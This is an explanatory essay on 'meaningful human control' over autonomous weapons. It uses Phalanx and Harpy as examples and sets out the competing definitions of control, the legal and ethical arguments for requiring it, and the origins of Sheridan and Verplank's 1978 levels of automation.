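# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and the Sheridan–Verplank levels of automation

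## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where can a human stand in its use?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such weapons for more than forty years, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and for a long time they drew little protest. Concern has grown as armed forces have bought weapons that search wider areas for a wider range of targets. Since 2013 campaigners, scholars and many states have demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the phrase's meaning is still disputed. One way to make it precise is to use the ten levels of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, and to forbid weapons above a certain level.

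The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. States negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva and works by consensus.

### The critical functions

A weapon is usually defined as autonomous if it, rather than a human, performs a few particular tasks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting. Others list identifying the target separately, but this makes little difference because a weapon cannot select a target that its sensors have not picked out.

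The ICRC describes how these weapons work in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, sensors measure heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of object, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user has therefore chosen a kind of target, and perhaps an area and a period, but not the particular object that the weapon will hit, and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

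An autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under pressure fits the definition, and the ICRC treats it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) reproduces a classification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that includes more complex examples: air defence systems, devices that protect armoured vehicles by intercepting rockets, robotic sentries, and munitions that circle over an area in search of a target.

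Several familiar technologies are not autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard, but a person controls its weapons at all times, as Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. The drone may navigate by itself and still not count as an autonomous weapon, because navigation is not a critical function.

A guided missile fired at a chosen target is not an autonomous weapon either, even if it relies heavily on computers. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who shoots at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and a computer steers the missile after launch, but the pilot chose that aircraft. A cruise missile flies a long way to a target that a human chain of command identified and approved beforehand. However, some guided munitions can identify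 and engage targets that are out of sight of the aircraft that released them, and these do count as autonomous. The Stockholm institute's classification includes the British Dual-Mode Brimstone in this group.

Decision-support systems are the hardest to distinguish from autonomous weapons in practice. The software proposes or ranks targets, people decide whether to attack them, and a separate weapon fires. In its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, the ICRC lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons but warns that people may rely too heavily on their output.

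### Phalanx, from activation to impact

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, a warship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea*, and it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021).

The crew operates the gun from a local panel or a remote one in the ship's combat information centre, and chooses between automatic and manual modes. A search radar sweeps the air around the ship and feeds the range, speed and heading of each contact to a computer. The computer discards contacts that are moving away, that could not manoeuvre to hit the ship, or that fly outside a band of speeds the operator can adjust. If a contact passes these tests, the mount swings round and a second, more precise radar tracks it.

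The next step depends on the mode, as described in *Fire Control Radar Systems*, a chapter of a U.S. Navy training manual for sailors. In manual mode the system displays a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer opens fire without waiting for the operator, tracks the result and determines whether it has destroyed the target. The operator can still override the system to break off the engagement.

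The same chapter puts the time between the first detection of an anti-ship cruise missile and its engagement at less than a minute, and the operator has only part of that minute to notice a mistake, understand it and react. Most of the human decisions therefore come earlier. At least thirty countries had supervised defensive systems of this general type in 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the system, and watching it and switching it off if circumstances change, without needing to press a button for each target.

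During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds struck the *Missouri*. The *Jarrett*'s crew had chosen a mode in which something like chaff could trigger the gun, but had left the gun to select the target. RTX's *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, describes control stations on newer versions that let operators track and identify a target by sight before the engagement.

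### Harpy, from launch to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area until it finds a target. IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. That ability is the main reason to buy one, because radar crews move their sets and switch them on and off.

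Before launch, people decide where Harpy will search and for what type of target. The aircraft launches from a canister on the ground or on a ship, flies to the area by itself and circles. Its seeker detects radar emissions. When a signal fits the parameters, the aircraft dives on the source and explodes. Harpy can fly missions of up to nine hours, according to Palladyne AI's vendor page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*.

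Launching Harpy is thus the last human decision, as Saxon (2016) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, and it is not a judgment about a particular target. A spokesperson for the manufacturer disputed this in 2015, telling Saxon that a person always takes part when the weapon acquires a target and that current systems had no loitering mode. Saxon countered with the company's promotional material, which describes Harpy loitering for hours and attacking emitting radars autonomously. Later evidence favours Saxon's reading. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that works by "fire and forget". The brochure does not prove how any air force uses the weapon, however, and a seller has reasons to make it sound sophisticated.

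Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, as an example of a weapon that patrols a predefined box. During a flight of several hours, civilians may enter the box or the enemy may deliberately do something unexpected, and the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold. The person who judged the situation correctly at launch has no later chance to reassess it.

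That limitation comes from a design choice. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller model that has a camera as well as a radar seeker and can abort an attack and try again. IAI says in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop the attack at any stage.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, engineers and diplomats describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that, for a weapon, ends in a strike.

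A human **in the loop** must approve each engagement. For example, a Phalanx in manual mode does not fire until its operator fires it.

A human **on the loop** can only stop an engagement. The same operator is on the loop once the gun is in automatic mode. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* describes this position as supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate.

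A human **out of the loop** can do neither. A person who launches a fire-and-forget Harpy is out of the loop from then on.

Saxon calls this phraseology deceptively simple, with some justification, partly because the human's position depends on how a weapon is used as much as on the weapon itself. A sailor can move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting on the same gun. A rule that forbids a type of hardware would not account for this.

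The shorthand also covers only the end of a longer chain of decisions. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, troops storm a building after a senior commander has set the rules of engagement and a local commander has authorised the mission. Each soldier then has a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. The commanders and the soldiers all exercise some control. Likewise, somebody chose the area the Harpy flew into, so "out of the loop" does not mean that no human decided anything. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels divide the work between human and computer more finely than these labels do.

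### Automated or autonomous?

Many writers have tried to separate old, predictable machines from new and worrying ones by calling the first "automated" and the second "autonomous", but they draw the line in different places. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports a usage from the literature in which an automatic machine makes a simple mechanical response to its surroundings, an automated one follows more complex rules, and an autonomous one has some ability to learn. Saxon, drawing partly on a Pentagon planning document, distinguishes an automatic system, which runs through a fixed program, from an autonomous one, which chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that humans have set.

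Phalanx shows the trouble with these tests, because it can accurately be called automated or autonomous, depending on the definition. It follows programmed rules and does not learn, which makes it automated. Yet the U.S. Navy describes it as "capable of autonomously performing" its own search, evaluation, tracking and engagement.

Autonomous weapons are hard to define partly because autonomy is a matter of degree. Firlej and Taeihagh note that weapons vary more or less continuously in how often they need an operator, how well they cope with uncertain surroundings, and how many of a mission's decisions they can handle, with no natural break in any of these. A weapon can also be autonomous in one function and not in another. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish the trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself but does not choose its target, while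 a Samsung sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but cannot move from place to place. Asking whether such a weapon is autonomous as a whole invites a dispute about wording, and philosophers disagree about what autonomy is even in people.

The definition by critical functions avoids much of this because it depends on what the weapon does after activation, not on how sophisticated it is. But the definition is broad. It covers landmines and ships' guns as well as future weapons, so a state can accept it without saying which autonomous weapons it would forbid.

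### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon discussed here. The duties at issue govern how attacks are carried out.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They must also spare fighters who are surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have put out of action.
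- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to spare civilians. They have to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

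The law places these duties on people, sometimes explicitly. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires certain precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law can work only through human decisions, for which someone can then be held responsible. It also argues that the duties require judgments that depend on context. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for private gain keeps protection from attack, while one who does so to help the enemy loses it for as long as the participation lasts. A sensor might register the same movements in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk.

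With an autonomous weapon, a person has to make these judgments before knowing what the weapon will strike. In the ICRC's view, when activating the weapon, the user must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. How hard this is depends on the target and the setting. An enemy radar or an incoming missile is military by nature and will remain so for the whole flight, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks much like a truck in which a family is fleeing. Even with Harpy, which targets radars, the proportionality judgment depends on who is near the radar some hours after launch.

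Most of these problems are small in current practice because militaries typically use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees those limits loosening. It argues that the duty of precautions may sometimes require a commander to choose a different weapon that lets a person stop the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. States disagree about how much of this is already required by law, which is partly why the ICRC wants a new treaty.

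## What does "meaningful human control" require?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises any strike. But it added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

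Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, examines this mismatch in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013). The group published the paper and a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

People set some parameters of every mission, even one carried out by a fully autonomous weapon, so a government can promise "human control" and give up almost nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and long-term effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed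 the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the results. One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed separate consideration.

The group Article 36 did not treat existing ship-mounted anti-missile guns as an obvious breach. Their users argue that these guns are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long the system runs. The group complained that the ministry had set no limits on location or duration.

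### How the phrase spread

When states first discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in May 2014, many welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more study. In 2015 more than a thousand researchers signed an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Denmark said that all use of force must remain under such control. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. This description is useful for a campaign, but if autonomous weapons lack such control by definition, nobody can ask whether a particular one, such as Phalanx in automatic mode, is under control.

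The phrase is still in use. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) reports that the term gained significant traction in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on states' views, although the United States objects to "control" and prefers "judgment". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, argues for meaningful human control of artificial intelligence across the Defense Department.

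In an early assessment, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) saw several advantages in the idea of meaningful human control. People can discuss it without technical training and without predicting how the technology will develop. It fits IHL, under which humans are responsible for decisions. It also leaves room for ethical concerns that a debate limited to definitions or legal compliance would leave out.

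UNIDIR's doubts were mostly practical, such as how a person keeps control when the enemy jams the link to the weapon, or when two sides' machines react faster than anyone can follow. Limits on time and place would help, and they have a precedent in the 1907 Hague Convention, which restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active. But a time limit achieves little if the crew reactivates the weapon whenever the limit expires. UNIDIR also distinguished between predicting what a weapon will do and predicting the effects, which people often confuse. An engineer may know exactly what a weapon will do on detecting a signal and still be unable to predict the result, because that depends on what else is nearby.

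### Two lists of conditions

The two best-known attempts to define meaningful human control have opposite starting points. Horowitz and Scharre, at the Center for a New American Security, looked at how armed forces already use weapons and asked what the accepted cases have in common. They reasoned that a definition that would outlaw large numbers of uncontroversial weapons must have missed what is new about autonomy. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, started instead from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and the second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive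 sense. Roff and Moyes then asked what makes any technology controllable and applied the answer to the use of force.

| | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use | Enough information on the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful |
| Human action | Timely action by a person, and a potential for timely intervention | An informed, conscious decision to use the weapon |
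| Technology | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Designed and tested so that trained operators can control its use |
| Accountability | A condition in its own right, "to a certain standard" | A result of meeting the information and decision conditions |
| What people must control | Each attack, at the tactical level | Left open |

Both lists exclude an extreme case that Horowitz and Scharre describe, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea at what or why.

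Proposals differ on whether a commander must be able to stop an attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that almost no weapon in history would meet this standard. A catapult stone, for example, could not be called back, and whoever fired it did not have a perfect view of where it would land. They argued that even a fire-and-forget weapon can be under meaningful human control, provided that trained people know its limits and how it behaves in a given setting.

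Roff and Moyes ask for a capacity for timely intervention, but this requirement is weaker than it sounds. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-off would apparently be enough. Their transparency condition is more demanding. A user should be able to question the system about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions, which is fairly easy with a gun that follows fixed rules and much harder with software that has learned from examples.

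### Control over what?

The last row of the table matters most because the same weapon can meet or fail the standard of meaningful human control depending on how much of the surrounding activity one counts.

Roff and Moyes argue that people must control each attack, as the law defines "attack". Because IHL makes people responsible for taking precautions, they infer that a person must exercise judgment over every attack, at the lowest level where the law requires it. A general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They reason that as a weapon operates over a larger area and a longer period, the commander has less information and eventually cannot predict much.

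Nobody has settled how much a single attack can include. Suppose a commander launches a group of loitering munitions to destroy every air-defence radar in a province over two days. The commander needs to make only one decision if this is one attack, but dozens if each radar is a separate attack. Roff and Moyes see the risk that armed forces will define "attack" too broadly, and they want the control requirement to prevent this. But they define the requirement in terms of attacks, so it can't do so until someone specifies how far apart the targets may be and how long an attack may last. They admit that these questions are open.

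Horowitz and Scharre find control at several levels and do not choose between them. In their example of soldiers storming a building, both the soldiers and their commanders exercise control. Designers also exercise some control when they make a weapon that people can use lawfully. In an air strike on a target chosen in advance, lawyers, staff officers and commanders approve the target, the pilot flies there, and sensor pods and computers find it and guide the bomb. The organisation as a whole has much more control than the pilot alone. Horowitz and Scharre accept this, as long as each person answers for their own part and does not trust the others blindly.

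Scholars disagree about whether a human must be involved at the time of an attack. Roorda holds that an autonomous weapon can remain under control even if nobody is involved when it attacks, provided commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped start the campaign against these weapons, argues that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Treating control as a property of the weapon fits neither view. It also works badly because a sailor can change the human's role on a Phalanx by changing its mode.

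### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to explain the idea of control behind these lists in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They draw on the theory of "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in the debate about free will. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and recognise every reason to help, but be unable to go out because their mechanism does not respond to those reasons. Someone under hypnosis or brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that is not their own.

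Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include machines in the mechanism. When a crew fires a computerised gun, the mechanism that produces the shot consists of the computer, the display, the procedures and the people, and the two conditions apply to the whole mechanism.

They call the first condition tracking. The system has to be responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software stand between a person and the effect. They explain responsiveness with an idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. For a weapon the test has two halves:

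- If there were a decisive reason against the strike, such as children at the target, the system would detect it and hold fire.
- If there were no such reason, the system would not wrongly report one, and it would carry out what the relevant people wanted.

A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Researchers once trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but they found that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking only has to be reliable enough for the system's purpose. The relevant reasons may be those of any human being, such as a designer or a legislator, and not only the operator's.

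Tracing requires a person who can answer for the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Similarly, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

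Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon: how it compares with human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how closely people need to supervise it, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this, or that a legal duty would be enough to make commanders feel that the weapon's actions are their own.

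### One gun, two engagements

The tests for meaningful human control are separate from the question of who fires the weapon. A hypothetical example is a ship's gun that works like Phalanx but cannot tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one.

In the first engagement, the frigate is in open sea and the captain expects missiles. She knows about the gun's weakness, so she clears friendly aircraft from the sector and arranges for a radio warning if any need to come back, in which case the crew will switch the gun to manual. Then she puts the gun in automatic mode. A missile appears, and the gun destroys it before anyone has reacted.

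Although nobody approved that particular shot, the gun's behaviour tracked the captain's reasons. If a friendly aircraft had been approaching, the warning would have come and the gun would not have fired. This required the gun, the captain and the radio procedure together. The tracing condition was also met, because the captain understood the weapon and knew that she would be held responsible for what it hit.

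In the second engagement, the gun is on another ship and in manual mode. A damaged friendly jet is flying straight towards it. The display recommends firing, and the operator presses the button, having been trained only to do so whenever that recommendation appears.

A human in the loop approved the engagement, but it failed both tests. Tracking fails because the result would have been the same whether a friend or a missile was coming. Tracing fails because each person involved has at most half of what it requires. The engineers know the gun cannot recognise friends, but they assume the crew will check and do not feel responsible for how the crew uses it. The captain knows she is responsible for every shot, but she believes the gun recognises friends. The operator thinks he is passing on the computer's decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this same division between programmers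 and commanders as a case where no agent satisfies the tracing condition.

Suppose someone had told the second captain about the weakness and she had left the drill unchanged. Tracing would then succeed, because she understood the danger and her own responsibility, but the jet would still be lost. So there can be someone to blame even when people have very little control over what happens.

The USS *Jarrett*'s shots at the *Missouri* look like a failure of tracking, because the gun responded to features that chaff shares with a missile. Whether tracing also failed depends on what the crew understood about chaff when they chose automatic mode.

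One odd result of this account is that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack passes both tests, since the weapon does what she wants for her own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, saying that control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. That seems right, but the account then depends heavily on what "relevant" means. The relevant reasons that the weapon must track could be the commander's or the law's, and people who disagree about which will disagree about whether the weapon is under control.

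More recently, Kozlovski (2025) objected in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons, when weighed against each other, do not always favour a single action. Proportionality is a natural example, because nobody can say exactly how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth. If two conscientious commanders could decide differently on the same facts, a machine could strike or hold back and be equally responsive to reasons. Something other than human reasons would then determine whether it struck. Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking.

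### Why demand control at all?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue for human control on grounds of legal compliance, accountability and human dignity. These three arguments are independent and support different rules.

The legal compliance argument for human control is that machines cannot yet make the judgments that IHL requires, so people must make them. The Ministry of Defence had described proportionality as difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected to treating proportionality as a problem with a solution, arguing that the rule requires a moral judgment by someone who is free to break it, and that the law gets its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply.

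The best reply comes from the lawyer Rebecca Crootof, who argues that if the aim is to protect people, control is valuable only when it does so, and sometimes it does the opposite. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a human pilot. The bomber keeps a person closer to the action, but the guided munition puts fewer soldiers at risk and, because it is more accurate, needs less explosive and is likely to harm fewer civilians. A rule that favoured the bomber because it gives more human control would defeat the aim of protecting people. Crootof would therefore treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as a floor, and reject any reading of meaningful human control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians.

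Her reply succeeds against strict versions of the demand, such as a duty to be able to abort every attack. It is weaker against the milder claim that people must know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, because commanders already need that knowledge. Roff and Moyes also counter that telling states to comply with the law is not enough if states can redefine an "attack" until one human judgment covers a whole campaign. Still, if the case for control rests on the poor performance of machines, it weakens as machines improve. That may already have happened with defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person can get the crew killed.

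The argument from accountability usually appeals to a *responsibility gap*, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven associate with the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, among others. We blame people for what they could foresee and control. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a group of civilians. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target. The programmers could not foresee the situation, and the commander gave a lawful order. The weapon selected the target, but we cannot sensibly blame or punish a weapon, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real case of this type from the Iraq war in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

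Human Rights Watch has argued that requiring meaningful human control would avoid the gap in liability, because someone would then be liable. Crootof thinks it would not. A well-trained commander with good information could use a thoroughly tested weapon that unexpectedly does something amounting to a serious violation. Every condition on Horowitz and Scharre's list would be met, and it would be clear who was in control. But international criminal law punishes wilful acts, and nobody would have acted wilfully, so the gap would remain. Crootof proposes a new liability regime of "war torts", which would recognise the fault of states and compensate victims.

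Others deny that there is much of a gap. Roff and Moyes say that it appears when people treat weapons as agents, and that if we treat them as tools, we can use or adapt existing rules on command responsibility, recklessness and dereliction of duty. Roff compares an advanced autonomous weapon to the marine mammals that navies train to find mines, whose handlers can be at fault for training them badly. Kozlovski's distinction between kinds of responsibility also helps. A commander may be *answerable* for a strike, meaning that she has to explain it, without being *accountable* in the sense of deserving blame. A control requirement can ensure that someone is answerable, and it can close gaps that come from ignorance, as in the second engagement above. It cannot guarantee that someone is to blame whenever a weapon goes wrong, but we have no such guarantee with ordinary weapons either.

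According to the argument from dignity, it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies, however good its decisions are. The Holy See, among others, has defended this view. UNIDIR discusses a version based on intent, under which no human life should be taken unless a person intended that result.

One reply, which UNIDIR mentions briefly, is that a weapon may do exactly what the responsible person intended. If so, it is unclear why it should matter whether someone was operating it at the time. The intention might even be found in the programming. A defender can answer that a general intention to kill whoever matches a profile is not an intention to kill a particular person. But that is equally true of someone who lays a landmine or shells a trench. The defender must either accept that the argument also condemns much of older warfare or explain what selection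 by a machine adds. Crootof's example is also hard to answer. If the weapon under closer human control kills more bystanders, it is difficult to say whose dignity that control protected.

None of this refutes the dignity argument for someone who holds that some ways of killing are wrong whatever the consequences. Unlike the argument from legal compliance, it does not depend on the limits of current sensors. But it applies mainly to weapons that select people, and hardly to a gun that selects missiles.

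### Is the phrase empty?

People have complained from the start that the concept is vague. The chair's report on the CCW's 2015 expert meeting, which Crootof quotes, recorded that several states found it "too vague, subjective and unclear". Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control but would ban different weapons because they interpret it differently. The first thinks a person must approve every action, the second thinks a person must be able to veto actions, and the third thinks writing the software is enough control.

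More than a decade later, in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, the journalist and researcher Arthur Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. He adds that states have come to understand control as having certain equipment and procedures in place. A user can have a kill switch and a chain of command without ever thinking about either. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", which would require the user to be present, attentive and aware of their own biases and fatigue. An interface could enforce some of this, for example by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving a strike. He also mentions a proposal by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute to use the term "meaningful human deliberation".

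Holland Michel identifies a real weakness, but his word, "mindful", might not have done better, because states could argue about it for just as long. He also writes that a mindful act cannot be rushed. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could use a last-ditch missile defence mindfully, except by thinking carefully before switching it on. That again raises the question of how far in advance a decision can count as control.

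Defenders of the phrase say that its looseness is useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that its "constructive ambiguity" may help to bridge the gap between states' positions. They also credit the phrase with moving the debate from the boundary between automation and autonomy, where it had stalled, to the question of what control people ought to have. They propose a rule that draws on the levels of automation and varies with the weapon and its use. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a marker that work remains to be done, and think that diplomats who fixate on the word have misunderstood its purpose.

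Crootof makes the fullest case for leaving the term's meaning open, arguing that states often agree on a principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. IHL already restricts weapons in similarly open terms, prohibiting those that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Such standards clearly forbid some weapons, clearly permit others, and leave states to work out the rest through practice. They suit new technology, which a precise rule might fail to anticipate.

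But in her own example, landmines, the general standard did not resolve the dispute. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The ban came from a separate treaty that prohibited anti-personnel mines by name, and the United States has not joined it.

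"Meaningful human control" rules out an operator who fires whenever a light bulb comes on, and a weapon that roams indefinitely without anyone knowing what it might attack. States disagree about the weapons between these extremes. No one can say whether those weapons meet the standard until someone specifies what people must control, how recently they must have decided, and how much they must know. An ambiguous phrase can bring states into negotiations, but engineers still need to know what to build and commanders what to refrain from doing.

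### Command instead of control

If people cannot keep up with a weapon in real time, perhaps meaningful control should not require them to. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests judging the human role by command, which carries responsibility for how forces use a weapon but does not require constant, direct control. Officers already have this kind of responsibility for what distant subordinates do.

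Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, considers machines whose pace makes them hard to supervise. Some, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean, act so rarely that any supervisor's attention would wander. With a swarm, too many things happen at once. In all these cases, she would have commanders work through the weapon's decisions beforehand in simulation, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones, and take advice from experts. They would then sign an *advance control directive* that sets out what the system may and may not do while it is beyond human reach. Investigators could check the directive if something went wrong.

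The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that, despite some successes, such directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind.

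A commander's sign-off differs from a patient's consent because patients sign for themselves, while a commander signs for the people the weapon may kill. Devitt notes that commanders also take on some risk, including legal responsibility and moral injury (the psychological harm of having taken part in something wrong). That risk gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not mean that anyone in the target area has consented.

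Roff and Moyes would probably reject the proposal when one directive covers several attacks, since they require a human judgment on each. The proposal seems most convincing for a ship's gun on the open sea, where the facts that justified the directive are likely to hold for the few minutes that matter. For a munition that circles over a town for hours, it has the same weakness as a Harpy launch, even if the commander deliberated well beforehand.

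## What do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe?

The ten levels come from a study of underwater robots. In the 1970s, inspecting a pipeline or recovering an object from the seabed required a diver, a crewed submersible or a *teleoperator*, an uncrewed vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Many commercial divers were dying in the North Sea, and crewed submersibles needed expensive pressure hulls and life support. Teleoperators avoided both problems, but they were clumsy, and their operators could see little in muddy water.

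*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how computers could help people control remotely operated undersea machines. The 188-page report, from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, covers sensors, control stations, programming languages and what researchers then knew about operators' performance. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on the subject, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory. The report is about searching for, recovering and handling objects, not about weapons, and it was written for designers of such machines rather than regulators.

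The MIT engineers were interested in *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. With SUPERMAN, a system the laboratory was developing, an operator could program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the jaws on the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and turned it again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator, who could also stop the arm at any time by pressing a button or pulling on the control stick. If the program went wrong, it would probably do no more than damage the nut and waste some time.

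This is an example of *trading* control, where one party hands a task to the other. A person and a computer can also *share* control by working on the same task at once. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, credit the 1978 report as the first to discuss this distinction. A crew that switches Phalanx to automatic mode trades control, because it hands over the engagement and can take it back.

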